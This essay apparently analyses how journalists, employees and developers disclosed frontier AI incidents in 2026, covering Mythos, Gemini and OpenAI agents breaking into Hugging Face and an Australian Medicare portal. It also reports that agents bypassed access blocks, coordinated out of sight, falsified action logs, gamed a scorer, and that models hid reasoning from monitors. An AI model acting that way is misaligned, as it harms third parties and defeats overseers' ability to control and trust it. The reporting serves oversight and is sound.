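*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used software to sort 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 by topic and tone. Coverage rose sharply around major AI developments and policy debates, and its tone was mostly neutral to positive. Business articles were more positive, while articles on regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. A developer could therefore get more favorable coverage of the same model from business reporters than from security reporters.

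Both samples end before 2024, and neither study measured whether reporters checked capability claims before repeating them. Someone could measure this by comparing launch-day stories with later independent tests. Mythos Preview would be a good model to start with, because doubts about Anthropic's claims appeared almost immediately and independent results followed within weeks.

### Are warnings of danger marketing?

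The Associated Press reported that when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, some industry experts asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because such a warning also advertises the model.

Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft of the launch announcement for Mythos. Nolan (2026) revealed this on 26 March, 12 days before the official announcement, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and proposed giving it to cyber defenders first.

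The draft shows that Anthropic had planned a restricted release before any public reaction to the model. It doesn't show that employees privately believed the warning, because they wrote it for publication. Nolan also reports two details that support sceptics. The draft described the model as expensive to run, which is an ordinary commercial reason to limit access. Another file described a retreat where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, as part of Anthropic's effort to sell to large businesses.

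David Sacks, a former White House AI czar and frequent critic of Anthropic, said people should always ask whether the company's warnings were a tactic, but he called the cyber threat "more on the real side". He reasoned that models that write better code will also find more bugs, and that attackers can combine several bugs into a working attack. His concession is some evidence that the threat is real because he had no wish to help Anthropic, but his argument was general and he offered no test of Mythos.

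UK AISI, which supplied the test, called Mythos a "step up" from earlier models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did as well on the simulated attack that Mythos had been the first to finish. Any large lead Mythos had over its rivals lasted only weeks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had been more accurate than the draft announcement when he told a conference in April that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones in a few months.

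The tests showed that the danger was real, but they did not show why Anthropic publicised it. A company can believe a warning and also expect it to help sales, so proof of one motive would not rule out the other. The company's motive matters less to an official deciding whether to act than how often its warnings turn out to be right.

Suppose one new model in five is seriously dangerous, and a developer warns about 90% of its dangerous models. If it also warns about 60% of its ordinary models, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 27%. If it warns about just 10% of its ordinary models, the chance rises to 69%. Exaggerated warnings make a company's later warnings less credible, and officials who keep a record of past warnings can see which companies exaggerate.

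### What reporting brought out in 2026

Journalists were first with several important stories about frontier models in 2026, but they were not always the reason the company disclosed something.

| Case | First report | What the company then said | Time after the event | What the reporting did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Fortune, 26 March | Same day: Anthropic was testing its most capable model yet | During testing; 12 days before the announcement | Brought a planned announcement forward |
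| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Reuters, 4 September | Next day: OpenAI's agents had used wiki sites as message boards | About four months after the activity began | Caused the disclosure |
| Gemini's break-ins | Wall Street Journal, 18 September | Same day: a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems | About four months; seven weeks after Google learned of them | Caused the disclosure |
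| GPT-6.1 Astra | Wall Street Journal, 28 September | Same day: OpenAI would not release the model | Date of the decision not public; the launch was due in October | Came first, with OpenAI's participation |
| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Axios, 24 November | Both described their approach to safety, and OpenAI said new rules could slow releases | Continuing | Made an internal debate public |

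The Gemini case is the clearest example of reporting that forced a disclosure. During a hacking exercise in May, the testing firm Irregular gave a Gemini model a fictional target with the same name as a real company and accidentally left the model connected to the internet. The model got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into two others' with login details it found in public repositories. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

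Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The comparison is weak because these companies had not invited Gemini to attack their systems, as a company running a bug bounty invites outsiders to do.

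Google could have disclosed the incident publicly before the Journal reported it. Irregular had notified all the developers involved in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models by the end of that month. Google had already told the three affected companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, so the Journal's report made the incident public but did not alert the government to it. Even then, Google did not identify the companies or the version of Gemini.

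Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki by searching the open internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They could see what the agents had written, but not who at OpenAI knew about it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

The researchers published their report on the same day as the Reuters story, so OpenAI would have faced questions about the agents anyway. But without the two inside sources, OpenAI could have left the impression that it had only just learned the news too.

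The day after the story, OpenAI said its disclosure practices needed to expand and promised that within weeks it would release a framework for reporting such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, together with six incidents previously unknown outside the company in which models hid mistakes or made up data. The timing suggests that press attention helped produce these disclosures, but OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers over the attack on Hugging Face.

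Before the Journal published its story about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and reporting its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a statement to other media, she said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI was due to hold its annual developer conference the next day and might have announced its decision to pause the release there anyway.

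The interview mattered because a shelved model usually has no system card. Jain told the public which problems OpenAI had found, but a card would normally include how often they occurred and how the company tested for them. A reporter who gets such an interview can ask for those details and whether employees will keep using a model that the company thinks customers should not have.

The Mythos draft leaked because of a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing software, without an inside source or any pressure on the company. When Fortune asked about the draft, a spokesperson confirmed "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" but, in the remarks Fortune quoted, did not repeat the draft's warning of unprecedented cyber risks. Days later Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI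 coding tool’s source code*). Such accidents can reveal a company's plans, but they are not a reliable form of oversight.

The table includes only cases in which reporters succeeded. It cannot show how many similar incidents stayed secret, so it is not evidence that the press finds most of what developers withhold.

### Employees as sources

More than two dozen people told Axios in November 2026 about debates over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful models safely. The sources said some models had hidden their reasoning or invented a harmless explanation to satisfy the people monitoring them.

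Two dozen sources is a lot, but the number does not show how many had seen the evidence. Some worked outside the companies, and people who heard the same thing from the same colleague add little to one another's accounts. The headline, which said the models were "too powerful to ever release", also went further than the text, in which some insiders thought the problem was fixable. An article like this is good evidence that employees are worried, but weaker evidence of what a particular model can do.

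Warnings from employees who own shares in their company are more credible because those employees can lose money if a warning lowers the share price. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading on the day the article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the article caused the drop.

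Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Under oath, the employees would face penalties for lying, and members of Congress could ask them how they knew what they claimed. They would also lose their anonymity, and some would probably refuse to testify.

OpenAI once used contracts that discouraged former employees from criticising it. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to do so, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

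Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. By 23 May, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the promises. Six days of coverage undid a policy that had kept people quiet for years, partly because it also stopped them from discussing the policy itself.

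The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

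The law now protects some of these disclosures, mostly those made to officials. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 bar contracts that would stop safety staff from reporting to the authorities, but they do not cover talking to a journalist. They also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

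Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees additional protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars public companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud. This would help an employee who believed the company had misled investors about a model. But in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their case against Boeing, which had fired them after they talked to a Seattle newspaper. The federal appeals court, whose rulings apply in California, held that the act covers reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress, but not leaks to the press.

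European law goes further. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public if they first reported a breach through official channels and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act applies the directive to breaches of its own rules. But the definitions of an incident are narrow, so an employee who discovers an alarming capability may still have no breach to report.

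Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but usually only about their opinions. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism but kept its right to protect confidential information. A former researcher can therefore say that the company is reckless, but may face a lawsuit for publishing the test result that led to that view.

Two departures in February 2026 fit this pattern. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that the world was in peril and wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and, in the New York Times, criticised its plans for advertising. Neither disclosed a new finding about what a model could do. A journalist can learn more from a resignation by asking which decision prompted it, who else was present and whether there is a document that officials could request.

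### Evidence from other industries

Research on corporate fraud supports the idea that employees and reporters find things that official watchdogs miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
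|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other authorities apart from the SEC | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

No single group dominated the detection of fraud. Auditors and the SEC, which have the clearest duty to look for it, together found only about a sixth of it. Employees who reported fraud often suffered for it. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

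Financial rewards made employees much more likely to reveal fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Employees of AI developers have no comparable reward for revealing a dangerous capability. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases, but only for violations of securities law.

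In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck and his co-authors later estimated how much fraud goes undetected. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had new auditors and faced closer attention from everyone else. The paper compares the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at similar companies, and concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Nobody has established that AI incidents are equally hard to detect, but if they were, about two would remain hidden for every one that became public.

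Press coverage may also prevent misconduct. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at listed companies' nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious. These figures count only violations that regulators caught, so they would understate the effect if reporters had also been helping regulators catch them.

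These findings only partly apply to AI. Fraud and pollution are illegal, but a developer can often lawfully say nothing about a capability or a harmless break-in, so a reporter may have no violation to expose. Many reporters already cover frontier developers, but they lack access to the models and to people who can interpret the test results. The studies support protecting and rewarding employees who speak up more than they support any particular kind of coverage.

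### When companies respond by writing less down

Press coverage can also lead a company to restrict internal access to information that might leak. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the Wall Street Journal thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Weeks later, Facebook restricted access to internal discussion groups on platform safety and election protection that had been open to employees across the company. The change made leaks less likely, but it also meant fewer employees could notice a problem.

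Lawsuits have a similar effect. In a 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company for letting employees' chats auto-delete after 24 hours and for training staff to avoid certain words. He was "taken aback" by how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail, but he did not impose sanctions. Google was protecting itself mainly against courts and regulators, but deleting messages also keeps them from journalists.

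A company can also avoid learning something that would look bad. Four people familiar with OpenAI's response to the German wiki told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more closely at similar activity, but others, including legal advisers, had resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but if the sources are right, the company's caution may have left it knowing less about what its own agents were doing.

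Nobody has measured how much AI developers have cut back on record-keeping because of press coverage. The effect is probably weakest for test results, because engineers need them to improve the next model, and strongest for frank discussions of what the results mean. Those discussions can show whether executives knew about a danger and decided to accept it, so they are often what an investigator most needs.

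Reporters can reduce the incentive to withhold information by how they treat companies that disclose it. If companies that disclose an incident get a week of hostile headlines and those that stay quiet usually get none, developers' lawyers will recommend silence. In September 2026, reporters made Google's seven weeks of silence part of the story, which gave other companies a reason to disclose sooner. When coverage distinguishes companies that came forward from those that waited for a reporter's call, developers have a reason to keep good records and publish them.

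## Reporting incidents that reveal a capability

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of agents built on those models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. The simulated networks in UK AISI's tests had no defenders, but Hugging Face had a security team, so the break-in showed that the models could get into a defended network, which the tests had not established. An incident can be better evidence of a capability than a planned test. But a developer that reports one is usually also admitting its own mistake, which gives it a reason to wait.

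### Hugging Face, July 2026

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that includes most of the dates below.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
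| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice without knowing whose model attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about other agent activity starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
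| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, publish theirs |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken in. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, but did not give a full account for another 36 days.

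Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the detecting. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

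In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader in July would have thought that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the break-in at Hugging Face. But according to the August report, the alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the break-in.

The nine-day figure also depends on what counts as discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting, on 26 May, to connect its agents' behaviour with harm to another company.

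### Medicare, June to September 2026

In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. When an Australian government website blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access (early on 19 June in Australia) |
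| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals-intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
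| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The released documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials count 84 days from the event to the email, but the count is 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

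OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified", said the model had used it to read internal files and write a small test file, and offered evidence and a briefing. An official who read to the end would have learned that a model had broken in, but someone sorting the inbox could have mistaken the email for an ordinary bug report.

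Australia also lost time, because its systems had not detected the break-in and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

The incident showed less skill than the attack on Hugging Face. The portal was an old system, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super sophisticated". The incident mainly revealed that an agent doing ordinary research would break into a system after being refused access, a tendency that a test of hacking skill would not measure.

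### Anthropic, April to July 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April and that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a third that Anthropic used only internally. The public therefore learned of the earliest case three to four months after it happened.

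If Anthropic first learned of the break-ins from the testing firm Irregular in late July, as Google did in the Gemini case, it published within days. Its disclosure would then be a good example of prompt reporting after poor detection.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had also reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to detect a breach.

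### The delays compared with the law

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic's earliest case, if it learned in late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery | 9 days | 54 days | Roughly 80 to 120 days |
| Discovery to notice | Same day | 30 days | Days |
| Notice to publication | 1 day; 37 days to the full report | 14 days | Days |
| Event to publication | 10 days | 98 days | 91 to 120 days |

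No law clearly required a report on any of these incidents. Of the three state acts, only California's was in force, and its incident definitions all require actual harm, except the one about a model deceiving its developer.

The Hugging Face attack might fit that definition. Agents studied how to alter the records of their own actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports successful small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the records that outside investigators evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive people. If the definition applied and the 15 days began on 20 July, OpenAI's report to California was due on 4 August. California keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it received one.

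The attack better fits the EU Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

The Medicare breach was probably too minor for any of these rules. If they had applied, OpenAI's email would have been far too late:

| Rule | Deadline if discovery was on 11 August | Days late on 10 September |
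|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours (not yet in force) | 14 August | 27 |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 August | 25 |
| California, 15 days | 26 August | 15 |

These deadlines cover reports to regulators, and none requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI could have reported the breach to California and the EU on time without telling the Australian government. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its general data-breach rules protect personal information, which the agent does not appear to have accessed.

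### Why each interval grew

OpenAI discovered the incidents late largely because nobody was reading most of its records, which were detailed enough for it to later reconstruct the Hugging Face attack almost minute by minute. The company had concentrated on monitoring the written reasoning of models that did coding work for its staff, and paid less attention to models in research tests. Many test runs also shared login details, which made it harder to tell which agent had done what.

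People also misjudged what they saw. On 27 June, the staff on call knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of those messages.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. The search covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations and was reviewing 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). With that much data to search, some incidents will be found months late even if everyone works quickly.

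OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it understood what had happened, because it needed the company to cancel some login details. It needed nothing from Services Australia, so it could wait, and Kwon said that it had wanted more facts first. He also told the hearing that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for a technical contact. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had since learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

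Legal review may have contributed to the 30-day delay, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI's outside lawyers in the Hugging Face investigation. Companies often have lawyers hire the investigators because this can keep the findings out of court. This arrangement may make investigators more candid, but it also gives lawyers more influence over what the company releases.

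Fear of consequences can affect outside investigators too. METR wrote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. It said this affected its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

The recipient can also cause delay after it is notified. Services Australia had to confirm the flaw and secure the portal, and publishing before then could have helped other attackers. The nine days it took to inform the prime minister's office are harder to justify.

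### What an adequate report contains

The items that the EU's Code requires are a good start, but a reader who wants to judge the capability also needs to know which model acted, under what conditions and how often it failed. The developer should also disclose related incidents and say who checked its account. OpenAI's report of 26 August does well on some of these points:

| Item | What OpenAI provided | Result |
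|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Events from April onwards, including missed warnings and the dates of discovery and notice | Met |
| Models and safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol by name, the main model only as an internal research model, and which safeguards were off | Mostly met |
| Harm | 41 Hugging Face servers that ran the agents' commands and four private code repositories that the agents copied; one other affected service left unnamed | Mostly met |
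| Conditions and failures | The difficulty of the tasks and the effect of giving agents more time to reason, but no count of failed attacks | Partly met |
| Root cause | Detailed technical and training causes, but little on why staff let the evaluation continue | Partly met |
| Corrective action | A detailed plan, including a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, but few completion dates | Partly met |
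| Related incidents | Earlier misuse of Hugging Face accounts, but not the Medicare breach | Not met |
| Independent check | A separate METR and Redwood report on the agents' behaviour | Partly met |

The most useful technical detail is that tasks no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This suggests that agents were much more likely to break the rules when they could not succeed honestly. Other developers can use that finding to check their own tests.

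The report's most serious omission is the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for 15 days when it published. OpenAI could fairly say that this was a separate incident, and that Australia should not first learn of it from a public document. But it could have told Services Australia before 26 August, or written that it had found break-ins elsewhere and was notifying the victims. In its July notice, OpenAI said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That may still have been true in August, but it gave readers no sense of how often agents broke into other people's systems.

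IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reported that security practitioners still had questions about the standards and governance that would prevent another incident. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it handled such incidents.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI allowed it to look at material from 26 June onward, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's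 own investigation were out of scope.

METR's report changed the explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the codes that proved success, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

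METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks researchers conducting a full investigation should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggested that if developers would not agree, the law should require it for sufficiently severe incidents.

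### What officials did next

Australia set up a taskforce to review its handling of AI-related cyber incidents and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The breach has strengthened the government's case for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would support mandatory incident reporting.

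In the United States, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it published its notice. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, Axios reported. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though the attack may have given investigators more to ask about.

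Criminal charges are less likely. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why OpenAI was not charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act's central offences require someone to access a computer knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Someone suing OpenAI for negligence would not need to prove that intent.

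### Should the law protect developers that report promptly?

A developer may not report an incident because the report could help someone sue or fine it. Suppose an incident costs $10 million in fines and settlements if the developer reports it, and $30 million if the developer hides it and somebody finds out. On average, hiding is cheaper when the chance of exposure is below one in three. Halving the cost for developers that report promptly lowers that threshold to one in six.

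The objection to halving a developer's bill for reporting quickly is that it excuses negligence. OpenAI let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert, and resumed such tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. If a quick report halved the bill for such a mistake, a developer would have less reason to prevent it, and the victim might receive less compensation. Doubling the cost of hiding an incident to $60 million would also lower the figure to one in six, without reducing the cost of the original mistake.

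But heavier penalties for hiding incidents don't encourage developers to look for them. A developer that never searches its records knows of nothing to hide, and it pays the $10 million only if somebody else finds the incident. If reporting costs $5 million and the search itself costs nothing, searching is cheaper on average only when the chance of exposure is above one half. This is the best argument for protection. The Medicare breach was discovered only because OpenAI went looking, and Australia had not noticed it.

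Some existing laws protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, but the people harmed can still sue and use other evidence. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps companies' required reports out of evidence, but not the underlying logs. In aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

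A similar rule for AI could reduce fines for incidents that a developer discovers on its own and reports within, say, three days, as long as it also tells the victims directly. Victims should keep their right to compensation. The reduction should not apply to a developer that ignored earlier warnings, because such a developer could otherwise allow a risky test to run and still qualify by reporting the damage quickly.

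It is unclear how much legal protection would have helped in the Medicare case. Kwon blamed OpenAI's wish for more facts and its choice of the wrong contact, but if the company also feared a lawsuit, he had little reason to say so. By October, after public criticism and with better monitoring, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, without any new legal protection.

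## Disclosing a finding that is itself dangerous

If a developer's model finds a weakness in widely used technology, announcing it helps defenders prepare but also shows attackers where to look. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in late 2026, after unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and withheld the details. The public heard a week of rumours and then two official statements that seemed to contradict each other, and bitcoin lost more than a quarter of its value in three days.

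### How software security handles a flaw

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure. The finder privately notifies the software's maker, the maker distributes a fix, and the finder then publishes on an agreed schedule, often about 90 days after the first notice. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software behind bitcoin. Its developers released patches before the public learned of it, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

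Private notice achieves little if the recipient ignores it. In June 2025 Microsoft researchers told chatbot providers that an eavesdropper could infer the subject of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of the data. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* reports that when the researchers published in November, some providers had fixed the problem, others had declined to, and some had never replied. The security company Wiz found that many AI companies had accidentally published access keys online. Half of its warnings got no response or did not get through, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. A fixed publication date at least lets customers protect themselves when the company does nothing.

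### Why a flaw in mathematics is harder to repair

Two older methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, protect much of the internet, including online banking and card payments. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. If someone finds a shortcut for either problem, no company can fix the method with a patch. Everyone who uses it has to replace it, and nobody can privately notify all of them.

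Replacing vulnerable encryption takes years. US civilian agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up encryption keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Nobody can order an upgrade to Bitcoin, and its owners might have to move their coins to new wallets or have them frozen. New encryption also doesn't protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and stored, hoping to decrypt them later.

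Replacements for the old cryptographic methods already existed in 2026, which gave defenders one advantage. Cryptographers had spent years preparing post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers, and NIST had published the first standards for it in 2024. Officials could therefore tell people what to install without revealing what was wrong with the old methods.

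Publishing a finding immediately is much safer when nobody depends on the flawed method yet. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day.

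### The rumours and the papers of 30 November

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers its findings on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions (Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*). The US government also received drafts. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices with a special algebraic structure. ML-KEM sets up shared encryption keys, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures.

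Rumours about a breakthrough spread nine days later. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, dates their start to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". The next day, Nature reported on the rumour that AI had cracked internet encryption. On 27 November Aaronson wrote that an upcoming breakthrough would not endanger systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). By the weekend people were nonetheless speculating about the widely used RSA-2048 encryption.

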